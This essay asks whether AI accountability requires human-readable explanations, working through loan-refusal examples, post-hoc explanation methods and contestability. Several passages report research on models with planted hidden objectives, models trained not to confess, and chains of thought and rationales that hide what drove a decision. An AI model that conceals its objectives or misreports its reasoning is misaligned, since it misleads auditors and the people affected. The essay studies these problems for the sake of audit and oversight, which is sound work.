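# Must Explanations Be Readable by Humans for AI Systems to Be Held Accountable?

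## What adversarial review asks of an explanation

Accountability for artificial intelligence concerns who must answer for what an AI system does, and to whom. Much of the research on it deals with explanation. Machine learning derives a system's decision rules from data, and these rules can involve millions of interdependent values, so its builders may be unable to say why it produced a particular output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining outputs, mostly on the assumption that a person will read the explanations. Whether accountability depends on a human reader is an open question, and it matters most when the party giving the explanation has something to hide.

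*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) opens with the example of a bank that refuses a loan because of a model's score. The model uses the information in the applicant's file, such as her income, debts and credit history, to estimate the probability that she will repay, and the bank lends only if the estimate clears a threshold. The bank tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debts are high relative to her income. She believes the refusal is a mistake, but the bank would rather not reopen the file.

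A different dispute arises when an auditor examines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, for an objective that its behaviour does not plainly reveal. Researchers practise these audits on models in which they have planted such an objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. These and dozens of other oddities came from a single motivation instilled in training, which the auditor had to identify. Without a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into text, auditors succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model. Asking the model may not work either. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours, includes models trained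 not to confess.

The applicant disputes one decision about herself, while the auditor has to assess a whole system, usually on behalf of people who will never see the audit.

### Accountability as a relation

The definition of accountability that AI researchers most often borrow comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, defines the concept narrowly so that an observer can establish whether an official or agency answers to anybody at all. On this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may suffer consequences. The forum can be a court, an audit office or a journalist. A plainer word for it is "reviewer", which with AI covers whoever examines the system or its decision: the affected person, an expert, a court,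 a regulator or another AI system.

In this relation, the actor first supplies information; for example, a bank reports what it decided and on what grounds. The reviewer then questions the actor and may challenge both the conduct and the adequacy of the information. Finally, the reviewer passes judgment, and consequences may follow. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail, and they follow the same sequence. The applicant may get no reason, a reason but no evidence to check it against, or evidence but nobody to hear it. An appeal may exist without any standard for deciding it. Or she may win and nothing changes. On Stewart's reading, most explanation requirements address only the first of these failures.

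Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because, without a possible sanction, the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences need not be punishments, and the reviewer need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey the concept across several disciplines and list correction of the error, compensation and guarantees against repetition alongside sanctions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds updating the system as a separate step, arguing that the purpose is better future conduct. The natural remedy for the applicant is a fresh decision, and for the audited model it might be retraining or a delayed release.

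Openness alone does not amount to accountability in this sense, because publishing every number in a model does not oblige any particular reviewer to scrutinise the model or the developer to respond. The reviewer also needs standards to judge against, which are easier to find for loans than for hidden objectives. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, includes standards among the five elements an accountability relation requires, along with the actor, the forum, the process and the implications.

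Bovens had officials and organisations in mind as actors. Wieringa's adaptation to AI, which *No One to Blame* (2026) summarises, keeps people in that role. Developers and users have to explain and justify a system's design, use, decisions and outcomes to regulators and others. So the bank has to answer for a decision that the model produced. A court can cross-examine a loan officer about her own reasons, but the bank has to find out why the model produced its decision. It often relies on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method computes afterwards.

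Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, try to close the gap by treating a language model as a "proxy actor" and its written rationale as its account. They concede that the rationale may misreport how the model reached its choice, but argue that under Bovens's definition a reviewer judges the explanation given and doesn't need access to unobservable internal processes. This argument covers only the step in which the actor provides information. Bovens's reviewer can also question whether that information is adequate, and that power is worth little if the reviewer cannot look beyond the explanation given. Reviewers have reason to use it, because in their own experiments Nguyen and colleagues found that the chosen action systematically diverged from the stated rationale in all three models they tested.

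How much the questioning step has to achieve depends on what the two sides want. Review is adversarial when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues distinguish this from cooperative settings, where both sides want to find the fault. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) documents such opposition. It traces 43 real disputes over AI systems and sorts the institutions' responses into six strategies, which include denying responsibility, restricting the means of challenge and keeping the system opaque. The cases were chosen because they were well documented and high-impact, and because people had already made concrete demands, so the study shows which strategies institutions use but not how often they use them.

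A developer with a product to release and a financial stake in the result may have reason to resist an audit of its language model. The model may also give misleading answers because of its training, even when the developer sincerely wants to know the truth. The Haiku exercise tested only this second difficulty, because Anthropic had every reason to want its own auditors to succeed.

### Four properties of an explanation

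An explanation is *readable* if a stated human audience can understand its content. The definition includes the audience because a list of statistical weights may be clear to a credit analyst and meaningless to the applicant. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) similarly uses "interpretability" for the degree to which humans can understand a model or a decision, and points out that developers, professionals working with a system and the people it affects want explanations for different purposes.

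A readable explanation may be false. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the text-producing tool from the Haiku exercise. Their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), reports that when a model is processing a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool's explanation may say that the passage mentions a specific king who does not appear in it. They call this confabulation, meaning a fluent claim in an explanation that is false or unsupported.

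The king example lacks faithfulness. A *faithful* explanation describes what actually produced the output. The extreme case would be a complete printout of the calculation, which nobody could understand. For a language model, much of that printout would be activations.

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer while processing an input. A language model splits text into words or parts of words, converts each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, and the model uses the final lists to predict the next piece of text. Anybody running the model can print the numbers in between, but they have no labels. Nobody decided what the five-hundredth number in an activation should stand for, as somebody did for the income column in the bank's file. Training determines what the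 numbers represent, and it commonly spreads one concept across many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Someone reading the raw list therefore cannot tell whether the model is representing the rhyme it will use in the next line or a guess about the user's native language, though researchers have found evidence of both in activations. Some tools break activations into more meaningful components, but Anthropic says of its own earlier tools that the results are still complex and that trained researchers have to interpret them with care.

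An explanation is *probeable* if a reviewer can test it, or the system it describes, with questions, changed inputs or interventions and observe the result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose letting people query a model a limited number of times with input variations they choose. The applicant could enter a higher income, or remove a debt she has paid off, and see whether the refusal stands. If the bank allows these queries but offers no appeal, she can probe the model but can't use what she finds to contest the refusal.

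An explanation is *contestable* if it lets a reviewer challenge the decision or the explanation with evidence, before someone who can overturn it. Suppose a bank's refusal letter tells an applicant that she defaulted on a loan in 2019. She can take her receipts to an appeals panel with the power to reverse the refusal. The explanation is contestable even if the bank never lets her or the panel run the model, so it need not be probeable.

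*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally distinguishes two senses in which a loan refusal can be wrong. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for someone with her characteristics x, and τ the threshold that expresses how much risk the bank accepts. The bank knows neither y nor p(x), so it relies on a recorded version of her characteristics, x̃, and a model's estimate, p̂, and lends if p̂(x̃) > τ. A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if y = 1, meaning she would have repaid. It is *epistemically* incorrect if p(x) > τ, because her real characteristics then met the bank's own standard and the refusal resulted from an error in the bank's record or in the model. A refusal can be normatively incorrect without being epistemically incorrect, since a bank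 may correctly classify someone as a poor risk who would nonetheless have repaid.

Contesting a decision in either sense differs from seeking recourse, which means accepting the decision as valid and finding out what the applicant could change. Huang and Grote give the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved her loan had her income been $5,000 higher. This explanation is very easy to read and may help her get a loan next year, but it gives her much less help in showing that this year's refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations of this type, even combined with sound intuitions about lending, can show only that the model errs for someone similar to her.

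### The two views

The *readability requirement* is the view that accountability needs an explanation humans can read. Without one, the reviewer has not held the actor to account, however many tests the reviewer has run. People who hold this view need not claim that readability is sufficient, and they have good reason not to, because a readable explanation can be confabulated.

The *contestability view* is that an explanation is adequate if reviewers can probe and contest it. Reviewers still need standards, and somebody still needs the power to act. The two views differ on whether an explanation is adequate when no human can read it but a reviewer can test it and use the results to challenge it.

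Stewart's position is close to the contestability view: a person may have a perfect explanation of a decision and still be unable to challenge it. Stewart proposes a right to test the system with modified inputs, without disclosure of its internals. Yet the evidence from such tests is itself easy to read, since it consists of a changed input and the resulting answer. Stewart therefore shows that a readable explanation can be useless to a challenger, but leaves open whether a challenger can do without one.

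The readability requirement varies in strictness depending on who must be able to understand the explanation. Under the strictest version, the affected person must understand it. Under a weaker one, it is enough that a human expert who can take part in the review understands it. Under the weakest, any human will do, which may be of very little use in adversarial review because the only person who understands the explanation could be an engineer employed by the actor.

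It also matters what they have to be able to read. The requirement may apply to the explanation itself or only to the finding that a reviewer draws from it. Imagine a program that examines a language model's activations and reports that the model has a concealed objective. A regulator can understand this verdict perfectly well and block the model's release, although no one can read the pattern of numbers behind it. Combining the two distinctions gives six versions:

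| Who must be able to read | The explanation itself | Only the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | The applicant can follow why the model scored her as it did | The applicant can understand that the score rested on a wrong income figure |
| Some human expert | An independent researcher can follow the evidence for a hidden objective | The researcher can understand the verdict without following the evidence |
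| Any human at all | At least one person, perhaps the developer's own engineer, can follow the evidence | At least one person can understand the verdict |

Different disputes may call for different rows. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a single decision, where the information is for laypeople, from justifying a model as a whole. For the latter, they accept a division of labour in which experts justify relying on the model through validation, auditing and monitoring, and the public receives assurance that this justification exists and meets proper standards. The distinction fits the two cases fairly well, since the applicant has to detect the error in her own refusal, while hardly anyone expects a chatbot's users to inspect its activations.

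Kun reports an argument by Ojewale and colleagues that sanctions depend on audit results that a broad audience can understand. This supports making findings readable, and a defender of the contestability view can accept it, because as long as courts, regulators and the public are the ones who act on a review, they need to know what it concluded. The two views disagree about whether the explanation itself must also be readable. Someone who can read only the finding has to trust the step from the explanation to the finding, and in adversarial review the other side has reason to corrupt that step. The contestability view therefore needs some way for a reviewer to check the step without reading the explanation.

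## Why a readable explanation can fail a reviewer

The bank's refusal letter is easy to read, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the applicant should put little faith in the letter if the bank got its reasons by running a post-hoc method on a complex model. Their argument applies even if the bank did not lie.

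A refused applicant wants an explanation so that she can challenge the decision or do better next time, and a false one helps with neither. If the letter cites her debts when the model marked her down for her postcode, her appeal will address the wrong issue. Trust also depends on truth. People come to trust an expert whose explanations they can check over many dealings, and an expert who expects more dealings has a reason to be truthful, but an applicant may get only one letter.

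The next premise is that the bank has a motive to give the applicant an explanation she cannot contest, because it knows she may use whatever it says against it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that when a model is complex, several explanations fit the same decision and no fact about the model singles out one of them as the true reason. A bank's loan model, for example, may combine dozens of inputs into one number. There is no unique mathematical answer to how much each input contributed to that number, so each explanation method relies on its own convention. The bank can therefore pick whichever reasonable-looking explanation suits it best, and a judge would struggle to say what was wrong with the choice.

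Bordt and colleagues infer the bank's motive for doing this from its position, and their experiments examine the opportunity to do it. They do not document a case of a lender doing so.

### What the methods compute

Credit scoring researchers mostly study two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum. The weights are the explanation, and they describe how the model responds to small changes in that one applicant's file.

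SHAP compares the applicant's score with a reference score, such as the average applicant's, and divides the gap among the features in her file. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The calculation switches the features one at a time from the reference values to hers, records how far each switch moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order of switching. If the model is just a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. For that case, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the share of feature j as w_j × (x_j − E[X_j]), which is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

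A counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have secured a loan, comes from searching for a similar application that the model would have approved.

To see how far such methods diverge, Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to one person and one model. The Adult-Income data come from the 1994 US census and describe people by 12 features. The model, a gradient boosted tree, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it was right 87 percent of the time on test data. The methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which derives importance scores from counterfactuals. The standard version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, whereas DiCE ranked capital gains highest. Bordt and colleagues also published the charts for the first six people in the test set, so readers can check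 that this person is not an exception.

Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and were bound to disagree. They say this is their point, since a provider told to "explain" a decision may use any of them.

The disagreement is sometimes milder. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for the model as a whole. They agreed much less about the order. The rank correlation was 0.43, which could be chance with only eight features, and LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Order matters because a refusal letter usually has room for only a few reasons.

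### Where the provider can choose

Bordt and colleagues identify four things that let a provider shape an explanation, including the choice of method and the method's settings. LIME's user has to decide how close an altered copy must be to count, and a search for counterfactuals requires a measure of distance between two files. On the German Credit data, which describe borrowers by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. There is no principled way to decide which one the bank should send.

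The provider also chooses the model, and with it the exact boundary between approval and refusal. Models that mostly agree can still have quite different boundaries. On data about diabetes patients, linear regression and a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models whose predictions were identical. In 35.4 percent of them, the SHAP rankings differed substantially, with a correlation below 0.5. Models of different types disagreed most. This is partly because income's share in a weighted sum cannot depend on savings, while a tree-based model can treat a low income as harmless when savings are high, and SHAP's shares will reflect that.

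Each explanation in such a pair may be faithful to its own model. The problem for the applicant is that when the bank chose its model, perhaps for good reasons, it also chose which explanation she would get.

The last of the four is the reference data, the group of people with whom SHAP and some counterfactual methods compare the applicant. A very simple loan model is enough to show its effect. Suppose the bank adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of dollars, and lends if the total is at least 60. Our applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 5, so she scores 40 + 2 × 5 = 50. The bank could compare her with applicants who narrowly passed or with everybody who applied:

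| Compared with | Average income | Average savings | Average score | Due to income | Due to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who narrowly passed | 50 | 6 | 62 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 2 × (5 − 6) = −2 |
| All applicants | 42 | 12 | 66 | 40 − 42 = −2 | 2 × (5 − 12) = −14 |

Both rows add up, since 62 − 10 − 2 and 66 − 2 − 14 both equal 50. The bank can write that her income was too low or that her savings were too low. Anybody can read either letter, and each is correct by its own method. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the official commentary on American credit rules offers both kinds of comparison as examples of how a lender may select its reasons, so the comparison groups here are not contrived.

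Now suppose the bank made a mistake in her file, and her savings are really 10. Her true score is 60, so she should have had the loan. A letter about savings would lead her to check the entry that is wrong. If the letter were about income instead, she would check her payslips, find them in order, and probably give up.

The other methods would produce different letters again. In its simplest form, LIME would recover the weights 1 and 2, so the bank could tell her that an extra thousand in savings counts twice as much as an extra thousand in income. With a counterfactual, the bank could tell her that 10 more in income or 5 more in savings would have led to approval. The "closest" approved file depends on the measure of distance. If the method adds up the changes, the closest file has 5 more in savings; if it uses straight-line distance, the closest file has 2 more in income and 4 more in savings.

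The example suggests a small correction to Bordt and colleagues, who say that explanations are useful only when true, and that nobody can presume they are true in adversarial settings. Each letter is correct for the comparison behind it, but the bank hasn't said whom it compared the applicant with. Stating the comparison would be an improvement, although the applicant would still not know what the other comparison would have shown.

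Stating the comparison does not help when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives each of the joint factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the bank has misreported the applicant's credit use, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

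### What testing an explanation can establish

A reviewer who can probe the model may test the explanation instead of trusting it. Bordt and colleagues reply that such tests show at most that the explanation is consistent with the model's decisions. In a summary for general readers, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this consistency a weak kind of "sincerity" and warn that more sophisticated deceptions would pass. Both letters in the loan example would pass because they are consistent with the score.

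A reviewer with the source code and training data could rule out crude manipulation, but she would still have no standard for judging whether the bank's explanation was correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example by using their own data to check whether it treats men and women alike.

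Even consistency means different things in different tests. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a model penalises anyone with either a recent default or a very short credit history, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the default does well on sufficiency, because the default alone triggers the penalty, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the short credit history still triggers it when the default is removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. "Faithful" has no complete meaning until someone specifies what an explanation claims,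 and the bank's letter is rarely that specific.

Outsiders may be unable to do even a basic check of an explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers explanations such as LIME's, which give a simple rule that is supposed to match the model in some neighbourhood of the applicant. An auditor receives the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. To check a rule, she needs several people from the same neighbourhood, so that she can compare the rule's answers with the model's. When files have many features, hardly anyone resembles anyone else in all of them, and the neighbourhoods are often exponentially small in the number of features. If a neighbourhood contains one applicant in a million, an auditor with ten thousand decisions will almost certainly find nobody else in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users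 who pool their decisions and explanations could never audit the explanations in such settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. They add that passing the check would be necessary for trust but not sufficient. Their framework does not cover SHAP, and their results are less discouraging for an auditor who can invent files close to the applicant's and submit them.

Explanations can still be useful to a reviewer who can query the model. *XAudit* (2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, and finds that for a linear model one query can be enough if the answer comes with a counterfactual. In the loan example, the closest approved file by straight-line distance has 2 more in income and 4 more in savings, the same proportion as the model's weights. An auditor worried about postcodes could therefore see from that file whether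 the postcode had any weight, but only if she knew that the bank had sent the closest one.

These results don't refute the readability requirement, under which readability is necessary but need not be sufficient. For the contestability view, they imply that an applicant gains little from probing an explanation unless she can also probe the model.

### When the model writes the explanation

Language models can write their own explanations. A model asked to decide a case can add a *rationale*, a statement of its reasons. Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, working that they write out before the answer. Both are easy to read, but a model can give a plausible reason that did not produce its decision, even if nobody intends the mismatch. A separate method of explanation may therefore still be needed.

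*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests rationales in clinical trial matching, where a system reads a patient's record and a trial's entry criteria and decides whether the patient is eligible. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers rewrote the record so that the system's stated reasons no longer held, then reran it. For example, if the only stated obstacle is that the trial requires stage IV cancer, changing the patient's cancer to stage IV should reverse the decision. Across six combinations of system and model, the decision reversed in only 26.6 to 65.0 percent of cases. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change to reverse its decision raised its rate from 48.9 to 57.7 percent.

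Some of these failures come from flaws in the test, since a clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records judged only about 80 percent of them valid. A decision may also stay the same because the rationale omitted a second obstacle. The stated reason was then real but incomplete, and a patient who acted on it would still be disappointed.

To test consistency, the same researchers wrote a policy for what a system should assume when a record doesn't mention some condition. Even when they gave the system the policy's result for each criterion, its final decisions agreed with the policy in only 71 to 81 percent of cases. Two patients with the same gap in their records could therefore get different answers, each with a fluent justification.

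Researchers often test chains of thought by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a particular option, then checking whether the chain of thought discloses that the model used the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their working. Averaged over six types of hint, the share of cases in which the hint changed the answer ranged from 20.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

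*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and compares the model's working with the answer shown to the user. In 55.4 percent of cases the two diverged, with the hint appearing in the working but not in the answer. A reviewer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss evidence in the working. Divergence rates ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. Qwen3.5-27B was also the model that hints swayed most often, so a reviewer cannot infer from a candid answer that a model is hard to mislead.

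A model's chain of thought can be misleading too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons directly into a model's chain of thought. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Others were extreme, including a declared hatred of humans. The inserted reasons influenced the model's outputs, but the model didn't acknowledge their influence. The researchers knew part of the true cause of each output because they had planted it, but a reviewer of an ordinary decision doesn't have that knowledge.

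These experiments use artificial cues, and exam questions are very different from loan decisions. They also cover only particular models, although the reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's.

A company that deploys a language model can also influence the reasons the model gives. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on examples of norm-breaking behaviour and found that the models' rationales shifted from concern for safety towards self-interest. Instructions in the system prompt, the text that a deployer puts before every conversation, could bring out this style or suppress it. The retrained models also used the vocabulary of safety, for instance describing the concealment of information as "setting boundaries". The models were small, with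 9 to 12 billion parameters, but a deployer that can change the style of a model's justifications through the system prompt has much the same freedom as a bank choosing its comparison group.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is to stop using models that need post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished models whose structure people can read, such as short decision trees, from black boxes that a second model explains afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says this distinction organises the field. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes credit scoring as a field that has long valued compact models, including scorecards that award whole-number points. In the loan example, the bank could publish its formula. The applicant would see 40 + 2 × 5 and notice that her savings figure is wrong, without needing a comparison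 group.

Bordt and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a society unwilling to leave the provider any discretion should forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them in an adversarial setting. The provider would still decide which interpretable model to build.

This reply does not carry over easily to language models because, as Leonelli (2026) observes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, one cannot replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model to read the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, to do the reasoning. Experts would specify the network beforehand, so an appellant could challenge a particular link in it. By contrast, Leonelli says, someone who disputes a SHAP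 or LIME explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model.

The clinical-trial researchers built a similar system. Their language model translates the patient's record and the trial's criteria into logical statements, and a solver, a program that checks whether such statements can all be true together, makes the decision. The solver also computes the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. Those changes are guaranteed to reverse it in the logical version of the case. The weak point is the translation. In one benchmark of 363 cases, the researchers traced ten of the system's 59 disagreements with the official answers to errors in parsing the text, and 31 to the handling of missing information. Leonelli likewise describes the step from language to network as unsolved. This approach suits decisions that follow written criteria, such as eligibility for a trial or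 a benefit, but it offers little to an auditor looking for a hidden objective in a chatbot, because there are no written criteria to translate.

A regulator could instead leave black boxes in use and prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, so that the bank could no longer choose these to suit itself. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of a refusal notice justifies some of these choices. The notice should tell the applicant why the bank refused her when it approved others, which favours comparing her with people close to the approval line. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this comparison, although their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. That purpose does not determine how to treat factors that work together. Dividing their joint effect between them avoids counting it twice, but it can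 leave the most useful correction off the notice.

Under such a rule, the bank in the loan example would have to compare the applicant with those who narrowly passed. It would tell her that income accounts for −10 and savings for −2, which would leave the mistake in her savings hidden. A mandated method prevents the bank from choosing a convenient answer, but the prescribed answer can still mislead in a particular case. The bank would also still choose the model.

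Finally, Bordt and colleagues confine their criticism to adversarial settings. A developer debugging her own model can use a variety of explanations. She would want to see both rows of the loan table, and a hundred counterfactuals might show her where the model behaves oddly. Bordt and colleagues see similar value in scientific research and, to a degree, in medical diagnosis. But an explanation produced in one setting can be used in another. A bank's engineers may run SHAP to improve their model, and its lawyers may later put one line of the output in a refusal letter. Unlike the engineers, the applicant cannot rerun SHAP with another comparison group.

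## What a reviewer needs in order to probe and contest

How much of the engineers' access the applicant needs depends on what she wants to achieve. If she accepts the refusal and wants recourse, she needs advice about what to change, whereas if she contests it, she needs evidence that it was wrong. Huang and Grote point out that these two purposes call for almost opposite information. Methods that generate recourse advice usually leave out anything a person cannot change, such as the fact that he would have got an interview had he been three years younger. He cannot act on that fact, but it could be the best evidence for contesting the decision. Age, race and sex are hard or impossible to change, and decisions often should not depend on them. A bank that sends only practical advice therefore leaves out much of what an applicant could use to contest a refusal, even if it means well.

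Huang and Grote separate the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn a decision, and they define contestability by the first, lower standard. By that standard, the applicant needs information that shows a serious possibility of error, but not proof. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, add that she needs somewhere to take that information and a process for reviewing it. They analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework, which made contestability a separate principle. The submissions disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals, and saw it as requiring the same processes as a challenge to a human's decision. Most came from universities and companies, so the people most exposed to automated decisions were poorly represented.

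### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues aim at the higher standard, and start from the error itself. In their notation, d̂(x̃) is the bank's actual decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and d(x) is the epistemically correct one, which follows from the applicant's true characteristics. A decision that is normatively or epistemically incorrect is contestable in the same sense, whether or not anybody can show the mistake. They add two weaker conditions, which concern applicants whose files are close to hers:

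| Level | Condition | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ y: she would in fact have repaid | Facts the model never considered |
| Epistemically contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x): her true characteristics met the bank's standard | Wrong entries in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some file z close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
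| Somewhere inaccurate | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some file z close to hers | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The Anchors method searches for a short rule under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that all three explanation methods can reach only the two lowest levels.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the conflicts with decision trees trained on the German Credit data. One refused applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344. The closest counterfactual was a loan of 1,382, so asking for 38 more would have secured approval. For the same applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, meaning that a larger request locally improved the score. For another refused applicant, the Anchor combined a loan of more than 31.5 months with two categories of checking account. It covered 83 people in the training data,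 all of whom the tree refused. They compare this Anchor with an assumed rule of thumb that favours long loans to people in certain savings categories. The rule of thumb covered 29 people, ten of whom were also covered by the Anchor.

These are single examples, which show what a conflict looks like but not how often applicants would meet one. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual, and they let that tree overfit on purpose. It was right 68 percent of the time on test data, whereas approving everybody would have been right about 70 percent of the time. The smaller tree behind the Anchor reached 73 percent.

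Even a conflict as absurd as the extra 38 isn't enough to reverse the refusal, as an adapted version of one of their counterexamples shows. Suppose each applicant has a single characteristic x, between 0 and 1, which equals her true probability of repaying, and the bank lends when the model's estimate is above 0.5. When x is below 0.5, the model's estimate is 2x. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while another at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The first may rightly suspect a mistake, since they are so alike, but the mistake is the second applicant's loan, because both have a true probability of repaying below 0.5.

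LIME supports even less. When the true probability x is above 0.5, the model's estimate is 2 − 2x, so it falls as x rises. LIME would correctly show an applicant at 0.60 that the estimate moves in the wrong direction. Yet the model is right to approve her, and it decides correctly for everyone within 0.1 of her. Such oddities could still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard and start a review.

### Evidence for overturning it

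Disagreement among models can provide stronger grounds. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and a bank that repeated the process with different choices would get other models of similar accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues would have it draw a random set of these models and count their decisions about the applicant. They offer no full algorithm for contesting decisions, but they do give an estimator for this disagreement:

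θ̂ = min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

Suppose 30 of 100 models approve an applicant and 70 refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 percent of the models are wrong about her. This bound describes the bank's way of choosing a model. It does not give the probability that her own refusal was wrong, which depends on which decision is correct. Even if all 100 models agreed, that would not show the bank was right, because they may share a mistake.

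A wrong entry in the file is a simpler basis for contesting a decision. In the earlier loan example, the applicant proves that the bank got her savings wrong, and the model approves her when the bank reruns it with the correct figure. Her argument assumes that the model is sound, and a bank that relies on the model can hardly deny that. She can make this argument only if she can see the data the bank used and query the model with corrected values. Huang and Grote note that a counterfactual would expose such an error only by luck, and that the bank could more easily ask applicants to confirm their records.

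She may also have relevant facts that the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by software, for example, can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but the result holds in general only when the decision threshold is one half. Suppose a cautious bank lends only to applicants with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have an 85 percent chance. It lends to them all and is wrong about 15. New evidence then divides them into 50 with a 79 percent chance and 50 with a 91 percent chance. The bank now refuses the first group, about 40 of whom would have repaid, and four or five of the second group still default. It is wrong about 44 people instead of 15, although it has avoided more bad loans, which a cautious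 bank cares about most. An individual with good evidence should still be able to present it, even though more evidence may not benefit applicants as a group.

In all three cases, the applicant depends on the bank to train the extra models, show her the file or reconsider the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to follow its own standards. They leave open how to handle adversarial disputes, including who should supply the evidence and who should mediate.

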